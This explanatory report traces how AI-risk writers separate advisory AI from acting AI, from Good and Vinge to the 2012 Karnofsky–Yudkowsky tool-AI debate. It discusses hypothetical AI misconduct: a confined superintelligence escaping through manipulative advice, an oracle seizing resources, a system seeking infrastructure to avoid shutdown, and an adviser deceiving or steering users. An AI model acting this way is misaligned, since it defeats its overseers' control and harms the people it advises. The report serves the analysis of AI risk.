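# When Intelligence Becomes Action: Post-Human Intelligence and the Line Between Tool and Agent in Writing on AI Risk

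## What is meant by the point at which intelligence becomes action?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a point at which a capable system goes from only producing answers to changing the world. For example, a route planner scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which a driver can follow, change or ignore. A self-driving car can make the same calculation and then carry out its choice by driving the route itself. The car needs extra machinery for steering and braking, but its choice of route does not have to be more intelligent than the planner's.

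The route planner became a stock example through a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The critique, which the discussion page *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, used Google Maps as the model of an AI that informs people and leaves the acting to them. Writers draw the line between informing and acting in at least four places. Some say an AI acts when its outputs take effect without a person, others when it pursues goals, others when it no longer depends on people, and others when people can no longer stop it. Two authors who both say that AI "has begun to act" may therefore be making quite different claims.

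### The basic terms

An output is anything a system produces, such as a paragraph of text, a weather forecast, a travel plan or a block of code. An action is an output that takes effect in the world outside the system. A draft email is an output, and it becomes an action when the software sends it. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a similar line. It covers only systems whose actions "affect external state", which it explains as persistent changes outside the system. A looser definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), counts recommendations and predictions among the ways an AI system influences its environment, so a forecast on a screen may already count as influence.

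A language model, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, produces only text or similar data, so other software has to turn its outputs into actions, usually through tool calling. A developer gives the model a list of available functions, such as "search flights" or "send email", and the model writes a structured request that names one function and fills in the details. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which can then write another request. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an external service can execute an operation that the model could otherwise only describe, while the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay the same.

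A tool AI, or tool for short, is a system that computes and displays results and leaves it to a person to act on them. LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate, still explains the term with Google Maps, which plots a route but doesn't drive the user. Confusingly, "tool" also refers to the browsers, payment services and other programs that a model operates through tool calling. A model with many of these tools is close to the opposite of a tool AI.

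An oracle is a highly capable system whose only permitted output is answers to questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the calculator as a narrow example because it is far better than people at arithmetic and only answers questions. The concepts of tool and oracle overlap but are not the same. Calling a system an oracle describes a restriction on its output, and Bostrom allows that the system might be a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

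An agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with limited human involvement. Asked to "find out why the website is slow and fix it", an agent might read the server logs, edit the code and test the result. This is only a rough definition, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems and their safety policies, states that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. A much narrower 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the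 behaviour in advance. Russell told Scientific American, in *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple.

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, and most recent authors treat it as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the example of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system, given the topic, finds the papers and compiles the review without the person specifying which papers are relevant. Agency in this sense does not imply consciousness or moral responsibility. Chan and colleagues leave moral responsibility with the people who build and deploy the system.

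Affordances are the access and permissions that let a system affect things, such as a browser, a command line or a bank account. The term comes from psychology. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces it to Gibson, who introduced it for the opportunities for action that an environment offers a particular agent. A staircase, for example, offers climbing to an adult but not to a newborn. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses "affordances" only for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and "permissions" for its authorisation to use them. On this division, a company credit card would be an affordance, and its spending limit would be a matter of permissions. Where the difference doesn't matter, "affordances" can cover both.

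Affordances depend more on the deployment than on the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model may have a very different profile as an agent depending on its environment and the tools developers build around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that access can also widen after release. The restrictions on a system at release are therefore incomplete evidence of the restrictions on it a year later.

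### Four thresholds

These terms make it possible to separate four events that writers conflate. The events are labelled here as the execution, goal, independence and power thresholds. These labels were coined for this report and are not established terms in the literature. To compare the four, suppose a customer asks a system to book a flight to Rome.

The execution threshold is the point at which a system's outputs take effect without a person carrying them out. A system that replies with a list of flights and prices has not crossed it, because the customer still has to buy the ticket. The system crosses it when it sends a request to the airline, and the airline charges the card and issues a ticket without anyone pressing a button. This takes very little intelligence, since a short script that buys the cheapest seat every Friday would do it. A confirmation screen puts a person back into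 the process, although someone who approves twenty purchases in a row may not be exercising much judgement by the end.

If the flight is full, the Friday script stops with an error message. It has not crossed the goal threshold, the point at which a system pursues an outcome and adapts its means to reach it. Scientific American uses the same example: an agent that finds the best flight fully booked would need to change course, perhaps by checking another airline. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a goal-directed system more exactly, as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that has learned only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference. The booking system would cross the goal threshold but not the execution threshold if it replanned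 around every full flight and then only showed the customer the finished itinerary.

The independence threshold is the point at which a system can keep functioning without human support. To reach it, the booking system would have to obtain electricity, replace worn-out parts and repair faults after its developer and everyone else had stopped looking after it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises this requirement in a speculative scenario, where an AI with the goal of keeping its computer running might seek control over much of human society and its infrastructure to secure power and spare parts. Some authors reserve the term "post-human intelligence" for a system that no longer depends on human society in this way. Others use it for any intelligence far above the human level, whether or not it depends on human society.

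People tend to use the word "autonomous" both for independence from humans and for more ordinary abilities. When NIST announced a standards initiative in 2026, it described agents that work autonomously for hours, manage emails and calendars, and shop for goods. Such an agent still runs in a data centre that people supply, repair and pay for. The usual definitions of autonomy do not require independence from this support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, repeats Russell and Norvig's definition, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. A system could be highly autonomous under both definitions and still stop working within minutes of a power cut.

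The power threshold is the point at which a system could prevail against people who oppose it. Suppose the customer tries to cancel, the bank tries to block the card, and the company that runs the booking system tries to shut it down. The system has crossed the threshold only if it could prevail against all of them and any engineers, police and governments they called in. The example is strained here because buying a ticket unaided is no evidence that a system could overcome such opposition.

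Writers usually discuss the power threshold as "loss of control". Stix and colleagues looked for a common definition of that term and found none. One policy report in their survey, the Gladstone Action Plan, describes a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the loss is not necessarily irreversible. Only the stronger reading corresponds to the power threshold, because a faulty system might run out of control for an afternoon until someone unplugs it.

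### How the four come apart

A thermostat crosses the execution threshold with almost no intelligence. It reads a temperature, compares it with a setting and switches a heater on or off without anyone's approval. Whether it also has a goal depends on which formal test of agency is used, but it cannot change its methods. If the heater breaks, an ordinary thermostat keeps sending the same signal. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product.

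The reverse case is a brilliant adviser that takes no action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system called Scientist AI that would only estimate the probability of answers to questions. If it worked as intended, it could know more chemistry than any chemist without acting on any of it. Game-playing programs have a definite goal but are similarly confined. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, pursues victory through long sequences of moves, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that it can affect only the outcome of games in a simulated environment.

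The same authors score several systems from 0 to 5, and their scores show that breadth of competence has little to do with effect. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot without access to outside tools, gets 2 on both. The chatbot scores higher on generality, with 3 to the car's 2. These scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and the chatbot is long out of date. A newer model without tools would make the contrast sharper, because it would know more but could still act only through its readers.

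Independence and power do not always occur together either. A solar-powered weather station may run for months without a visit, so it is partly independent even though it has no goals. A system might also prevail over its opponents while relying on other people to keep its computers running, much as human rulers have relied on farmers.

### Other names for the idea, and why the differences matter

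The idea appears under many names, and few authors use the word "threshold" for all of it. Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact", the degree to which a system affects the world without human mediation, is nearly the same as the execution threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the difference between a financial adviser that recommends trades and one that executes them as a difference in efficacy. In Bostrom's vocabulary, a flight-booking system that carries out one command and then waits for another is a "genie". *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a researcher's account of a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, discusses a boundary between "epistemic advice and performative action" and the question of when an output stops being advice and becomes an act. The exact phrase "when intelligence becomes action" has no known originator. A personal blog has the similar line "When intelligence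 becomes agency" above an essay by maxziebell (2023), *Ethics and Agency in Advanced AI*, but there is no sign that other writers took the idea from there.

The distinction matters for risk because each threshold calls for a different safeguard. Human approval of consequential actions and the principle of least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires), both listed by NIST, apply to execution. The goal threshold calls for checks on what the system is actually pursuing. Independence is a reason for people to keep control of the electricity, hardware and money, and power is a reason to impose limits early, since an order to shut down won't work on a system that can defeat the people who give it.

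## How did early writers on post-human intelligence connect thinking with acting?

Turning off the power was one of the first safeguards anyone suggested for thinking machines. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping such machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", but he thought people would still feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another passage from that year, he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and "therefore" to take control at some stage (quoted in shortened form in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

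Early writers on post-human intelligence often argued that a machine could out-think people and then, sometimes within a sentence, described the machine as being in control. These are separate claims, and each needs its own support.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to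 tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage tend to omit the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early.

In Good's proviso, the machine is an adviser that tells people how to control it, and people do the controlling. His definition fits that role, because a machine could surpass everyone at intellectual activities without ever moving anything. The intelligence explosion also requires physical work. After a machine designs a better one, somebody has to buy the parts and assemble them before the second machine exists. In the famous passage, Good goes straight from "could design" to the explosion without mentioning who does this work.

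The earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) is more explicit. In it, people educate the first machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good suggests permitting it to improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In both cases, people start the process or allow it.

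In his 1962 essay, Good calls these machines "futuristic oracles" and expects them to make useful political and economic suggestions. They also design robots efficient enough to cause unemployment. The robots take orders from people, but their "brains" are probably inside the main machines and communicate continually with the robots' bodies. Someone who orders such a robot to dig a ditch doesn't direct each movement of the spade, so the oracle has crossed the execution threshold even though it remains obedient. Good also imagines an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably deciding to join into one. He calls this a possible route to world government, though no human would have made the decision.

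Good responded to the objection that machines cannot be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He said that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. A homing missile changes course when its target does, which is a simple case of adapting means to an outcome, and we can describe it this way without deciding what the missile feels.

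"Docile" is harder to interpret. A machine without aims of its own would not need to be docile, so Good must have thought that an ultraintelligent machine could have aims that conflict with those of its owners. If it did, its advice on how to control it would be its least trustworthy. Good took the danger seriously enough to propose an association for dealing with it in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970). But neither the 1962 essay nor the 1965 passage explains how a machine that was not docile would get from giving bad advice to doing harm. Good argues for the machine's intelligence in some detail, but he either has people give it the ability to act or takes that ability for granted.

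### Vinge's reply: rabbits and tools

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. A shorter text, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is probably the "slightly changed version" that appeared in the magazine Whole Earth Review that winter. The two agree on most points, but the shorter one omits some passages about confining a superintelligence that bear directly on advice and action.

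Vinge uses "Post-Human" to describe an era that begins when technology produces entities with greater than human intelligence. He would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. He lists four ways it might happen: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become closely linked to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. In the last three, there is hardly any gap between thinking and acting because the people involved already have hands, jobs and bank accounts, while a computer on its own starts with only its outputs.

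Vinge thought that the routes that work through people, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably easier than building an AI. He also complained that decision-support software was too "oracular" and wanted users to guide the program as much as it informed them. In Good's proviso, by contrast, the machine tells people how to keep it under control. Vinge's essay makes the same general claims about speed and loss of control for all four routes, but a claim that is plausible for an enhanced engineer may need more argument for a computer in a locked room.

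Vinge's essay comes closest to a theory of how thinking changes the world when it compares thinking with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that computers running such simulations at much higher speeds would produce a change as radical as the one that separated humans from other animals. The comparison explains well why a fast thinker would find plans quickly. It is less convincing about how quickly the plans would take effect, because even if a computer designs a bridge in a second, builders still have to wait for the concrete to set.

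Vinge replied to Good in two sentences. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the sort Good described, he argued, would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Both versions of Vinge's essay make the comparison in nearly the same words.

The comparison with rabbits mixes several differences together. Humans are more intelligent than rabbits, but they also have needs that did not come from rabbits and bodies that serve those needs. Nor do they depend on rabbits to build and power them, as machines depend on people. Any of these differences could explain why humans are not rabbits' tools. A defender of Vinge could point out that Good's machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, including planning and choosing between aims, so it can't be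 just a very good calculator. That is a fair point about ability, but ability doesn't give the machine a reason to carry out any plan of its own, and the comparison works only if the machine has one.

### Models that wake up

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive suddenly, perhaps surprising even the people responsible. He imagined one of the researchers protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" and saying they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If computers were by then widely networked and embedded in everyday devices, it might seem as if human artefacts as a whole had suddenly woken up.

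Catatonia is a condition in which a patient may be conscious but barely moves or responds. The word suggests that the earlier models lacked responsiveness more than intelligence, and it is one of the earliest images of a machine going from thinking to acting. The image combines changes that could easily happen separately. A model might become more intelligent, it might start to do things without being asked, or someone might connect it to more devices. In Vinge's picture, the devices are already connected, so a small adjustment to the model can affect all of them. He doesn't explain how the awakening would happen, and he says he has only analogies for what would follow a month or two later.

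Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If the brain turned out to have far more computing power than most people assumed, hardware improvements might level off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up". He returned to that possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In this scenario, machines could produce impressive outputs without ever beginning to act for themselves. But Vinge makes the difference depend on whether machines can take over the design of better hardware, so even here he treats action as something that comes with enough intelligence.

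### Competition and confinement

Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This explains how a machine could come to act without having any wish to, since its owners would connect it to outside systems to keep up with their rivals.

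However, Vinge's argument holds only if some competitors underestimate the danger or accept it. A machine that is likely to destroy its owner gives little competitive advantage, so governments in deadly fear of it would have less reason to race. His assumption may well be realistic, but he offers no historical case of a ban that failed in this way.

Vinge also argued against Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, who agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming soon. Drexler thought that people could control such systems with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely, an idea he later developed much further. In the symposium paper, Vinge describes this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". That remark, which the shorter version omits, shows that Vinge too read Good's machine as something that produces results for people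 to use.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and supported this with a thought experiment. A person is locked in a house with only a limited data connection to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences them, the prisoner could surely find a way out. Five years of the prisoner's thinking would take less than three minutes of the masters' time.

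In the shorter of the two versions, the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape", which could be anything from picking the lock to breaking a window. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. The prisoner only produces outputs, and the masters carry out the escape themselves by following advice whose consequences they don't understand. This is the essay's best argument for a link between thinking and acting, because the prisoner needs no robot, no network and no permission except to answer questions.

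But the prisoner's advantage in speed is limited by how slowly its masters respond. It can think for years between messages, but if the masters spend an hour reading one, the prisoner waits about 114 years. Its advice takes effect only as fast as people follow it, and they can refuse it or have someone else check it. Vinge expected such a "weakly superhuman" mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although a single week would give it about 19,000 years to think. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better in kind as well as faster, and such a mind might need far fewer exchanges to get its way.

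A larger gap in Vinge's argument is that he shows how an adviser could bring about its own release but only assumes that it would want to. He asks readers to imagine *themselves* in the house, and they naturally want to get out. A prisoner with no preference between staying and leaving would have no reason to hide anything in its advice.

The other way to restrain a superhuman mind is to build rules into it, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. This argument relies on people's motives rather than the machine's goals. It also depends on how much the rules would reduce the machine's ability, which Vinge does not estimate.

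### Two definitions of the posthuman

Vinge's essay allows at least two readings of "posthuman", because the era it describes begins with greater-than-human intelligence and also ends human control of events. Later philosophers separated these. Nick Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning "a central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology (quoted in Roden, 2013, *The Disconnection Thesis*). Such capacities could include cognition, emotional dispositions and "healthspan". A woman who used a new treatment to stay fit for several centuries would qualify, even if she kept the same office job.

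The philosopher David Roden thought that Bostrom's definition left out some conceivable posthumans. His example was the Borg from *Star Trek*, a collective with great technical powers whose members have lost their individual capacities for reflection and agency. The Borg seem to be a posthuman form of life, but they became one by suppressing some of the capacities central to Bostrom's definition. Roden also doubted that humans share an essence that posthumans would lack. He instead defined the posthuman by its separation from a network.

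He calls this network the "Wide Human". It consists of biological humans and the languages, laws, cities, tools and institutions that they depend on and that depend on them. A city stops working without people, and people could not do arithmetic with very large numbers without numerals that earlier people invented. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes at least a little to it. A toothbrush belongs because factories have to make it and it keeps people's teeth clean. Mobile phones and domesticated animals belong by the same reasoning.

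Roden then defines a posthuman in two steps. First, a "wide descendant" is anything that results from a technical process caused by some part of the Wide Human or by an earlier wide descendant. An engineered child or an AI system would be a wide descendant. Second, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if technical alteration has caused it, or something it descends from, to stop belonging to the Wide Human. Roden describes such things as going "feral", meaning that they can function and replicate outside the human network. In 2013 he said that AI at the time did not qualify, because humans had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it.

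Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes a phone in a landfill, which no longer serves any human function. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) excludes such cases by stipulating that only agents can disconnect. Becoming posthuman now means acquiring, through technology, a capacity for independent agency, including purposes that humans did not set. His minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, and the better it can exploit its surroundings to survive, the more "functional autonomy" it has. It doesn't have to be a person or respond to reasons. The revised definition combines the goal and independence thresholds and requires much more than the execution threshold.

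Bostrom's and Roden's definitions give different results for a superintelligent adviser that answers any scientific question better than every human expert but runs on servers that people power and repair. The adviser meets Bostrom's definition because its cognition far exceeds the human maximum. Like the toothbrush, it fails Roden's because it depends on the human network and is useful to it. To meet Roden's definition, it would also have to be able to keep itself going and pursue purposes of its own. The table applies both definitions to this and other cases.

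| Case | Bostrom: a capacity far beyond the human maximum | Roden: independent agency |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent adviser on servers that people maintain | Posthuman | Not posthuman |
| Person with a healthspan of several centuries who still lives in human society | Posthuman | Not posthuman |
| Machines of modest intelligence that survive, copy themselves and set their own purposes without people | Probably not posthuman | Posthuman |
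| Mobile phone in a landfill | Not posthuman | Not posthuman, because it is not an agent |

The third row is an extreme case. Roden thought beings with less than human capacities were unlikely to disconnect, though he did not rule it out.

Neither definition shows that intelligence leads to action. A being can meet Bostrom's by thinking alone. Roden makes independent action part of what "posthuman" means, but he does not predict that anything will ever meet his definition. He argues that nobody can have reliable grounds for calling a technology of disconnection feasible until someone has built a working model. He is more cautious than Vinge, who expected the transition within decades.

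Roden's definition is also hard to apply to borderline cases. In 2013 he already allowed that disconnection could be slow or partial, much as one species gradually splits from another. By 2018 he had concluded, after imagining a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any part of its own structure as finely as it likes, that his thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. No part of such an agent has to stay the same, so it is unclear what it would mean for it to maintain itself, and humans might not even recognise it as an agent. The definition is easier to apply to more familiar machines, since anyone can ask, for example, whether a data centre would still be running a year after the last engineer left.

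"Posthuman" has other meanings that have little to do with either test. Roden discusses the view of the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, who would apply the word to enhanced people who could no longer interbreed with the rest of humanity. According to Roden, Daryl Wennemann requires posthuman agents to be persons who can answer to reasons and belong to a moral community. People also confuse the subject with transhumanism, the ethical view that enhancing human capacities with technology is a good idea. Roden claims only that posthumans are possible and takes no position on whether they would be better than humans.

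### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Good compared machines with people by their intellectual performance, as people now do when they call AI "superhuman". The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), an essay for the magazine Noema. She describes raising her objection at a machine learning conference in September 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. She asked him how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She writes that today's systems have no feelings and no sense of their place in the world, and that calling them superhuman devalues human agency and hides what people care about in being human. Vallor agrees that powerful and unreliable AI is dangerous in critical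 infrastructure and that governments urgently need to control it better, but she thinks they can argue for this without calling AI superhuman.

The best reply to Vallor is that "superhuman" has a narrower meaning than she supposes. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without enjoying the game. Likewise, a system could outperform people at designing viruses or breaking into computers without any inner life, and its lack of empathy would not make its victims safer. On this definition, Vallor's examples of what machines lack may all be correct without counting against the warning.

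Her complaint about the word still has some merit. A reader who hears "superhuman" is likely to imagine a being with a will, and may then accept without argument that it would act on its own behalf, as Vinge's comparison with rabbits encourages readers to do. Bengio's definition does not require a will, or even action, because the tasks could all consist of answering questions. He uses a separate word, "superdangerous", for a superhuman AI that would also pose a significant threat to humanity, so he does not treat superior performance alone as dangerous.

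Vallor also describes AI systems as answering the questions people choose to ask and producing pictures and videos on request. That reasonably described most chatbots in 2024, but it doesn't cover the agents of 2026, which can spend a user's money whether or not they feel anything.

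## Can a very capable system be limited to giving advice?

Vinge's imprisoned superhuman escapes through its advice because it wants to get out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that engineers could build a very capable adviser that wants nothing. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it to donors. One of his main objections was that the institute assumed, without argument, that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be an agent. By AGI he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the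 institute had never clearly explained in writing.

### Two procedures with the same first step

Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action, A, would score highest on some measure, P, based on a fixed data set, D.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Find the action A that scores highest on P, given D | Find the action A that scores highest on P, given D |
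| Step 2 | Display A clearly, with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions | Carry out A |

*Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, applies the two procedures to a request to "prevent human suffering". The AI finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and keep everyone young. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, which could be killing everyone, since that would end human suffering. A tool would display both plans, and its user would presumably reject the first.

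If a program lists and scores possible actions in a separate part of its code, programmers can omit the code that executes them. According to Karnofsky, nearly all existing software allows this. IBM's Watson, which had played *Jeopardy!*, could instead display its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any.

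He distinguished tools from oracles. The institute's oracles, as he understood them, were agents with goals of their own that people hoped to keep in a box. A tool would need no box because, although it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, it would have no reason to trick anyone. The tool therefore stays below both the execution threshold and the goal threshold, while the boxed oracle has crossed the goal threshold and is kept from crossing the execution threshold only by the box.

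Karnofsky thought the main benefit of a tool was feedback. He imagined the institute building an AGI agent with a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checking the argument that it was safe. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. With a tool, people could read the plan, find its flaws, change the measure and run the program again.

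Some people had told him that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, would display a proposal for getting it. Once people had seen that certain kinds of collection worked as intended, they could let the program do those without review. This is a sensible way to introduce automation, but the program gradually stops being a tool, because the steps people no longer review take effect without them.

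### Tallinn's extra loop

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's concerns seriously. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records their call and the more than a month of argument by email that followed. Karnofsky compared the arrival of a tool-AGI to that of computer arithmetic. Once people understood how to mechanise addition, machines surpassed them at it almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. A good enough method for turning data into predictions might let machines surpass people at prediction in the same way.

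He then wrote the design as a few lines of informal code. The program builds a scoring function from the user's request. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome, scores that outcome and keeps the action if it is the best so far. The last line, `report($leading_action)`, displays the best action through something like the Google Maps interface.

Tallinn thought this design was unstable because anyone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and then takes that action. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program supplies both the goal and the execution, so the predictor needs no extra intelligence and no preference about oxygen.

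Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he doubted that a program that could only send data would necessarily accomplish as much as a well-funded human with a body. He also said that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone hooks it up to one, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". That remark is dated, because self-driving cars now do something close to this for paying passengers. But he was right about his broader point, that people would have to make the connection.

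Tallinn also proposed a test for anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle. The test is to ask it a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, and to explain what stops it from causing damage while it works. He reasoned that the oracle would prefer a future in which it has the answer, and that it may understand physics better than its designers do. He had earlier given the extreme example of an oracle that turns the planet into computing hardware. But Karnofsky's program has no preference about the future. If a question were too hard, it would presumably run until it reached some limit and then display its best guess. Tallinn's worry applies only if searching hard for an answer somehow makes the program prefer to find it.

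The two men agreed that the tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought the first greedy owner of such a program would probably ask it how to take control of the world, and might succeed. He was therefore claiming only that a tool would not turn against its users. It might still help one of them cross the power threshold.

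### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered publicly in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He allowed that an advice-only system might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or that it would make specialists in AI safety unnecessary.

He began with the search for a plan. Karnofsky's code examines every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even route-finding programs simplify the search, and some of the fast ones guarantee only that the chosen route is no longer than a known multiple of the best one's length. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of moves will do to a Rubik's Cube, yet it took about 30 years of research to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position. A general planner would return whichever good plan its methods happened to find easily, so the result would depend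 on the quirks of those methods as well as on the user's request.

The user might also be unable to check the advice. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as intended.

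These examples support Yudkowsky's argument less than they seem to, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can verify a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube in a minute by turning the cube. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells long before a patient takes it. His argument is stronger for plans that people can't test on a small scale, such as a new monetary policy, or plans whose harm appears only years later.

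Yudkowsky thought the real trouble started with the obvious remedy of making the program explain its plans in terms that people understand. To explain well, a program has to predict how its reader will interpret each possible explanation and choose between them on that basis. "Describe the consequences to the user" becomes something like "increase the match between the user's beliefs and reality", and a program with that aim chooses its words for their effect on the user.

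An advisory system also has to select which consequences of a plan to mention, since there are far too many to list. Yudkowsky imagined a plan for freeing up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A program built without the information that people value music might leave the overwriting out of its summary. So even an honest summary requires a good understanding of what people care about, and giving a system that understanding is the same problem that the designers of a Friendly agent have to solve.

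Finally, he showed how informing someone can turn into steering them, using an example adapted from a commenter. Someone asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that they will die soon and unavoidably. The person despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, so the program scores a complete success, though all it did was display a forecast. Changing how the program is scored doesn't obviously help. A program scored only on how good the result is might tell a useful lie, and one scored on the user's happiness might talk the user into taking drugs.

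Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more careful design, in which the program would compute a plan, print it with one fixed routine and answer questions about it with another. Neither routine would optimize its wording toward any goal. A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* similarly proposes separating the choice of an answer from the choice of how to present it. With such a design, the program in the disease example might still rank suicide first, because it is cheap and removes the disease. But it would display that recommendation openly, so the user could see that something had gone wrong.

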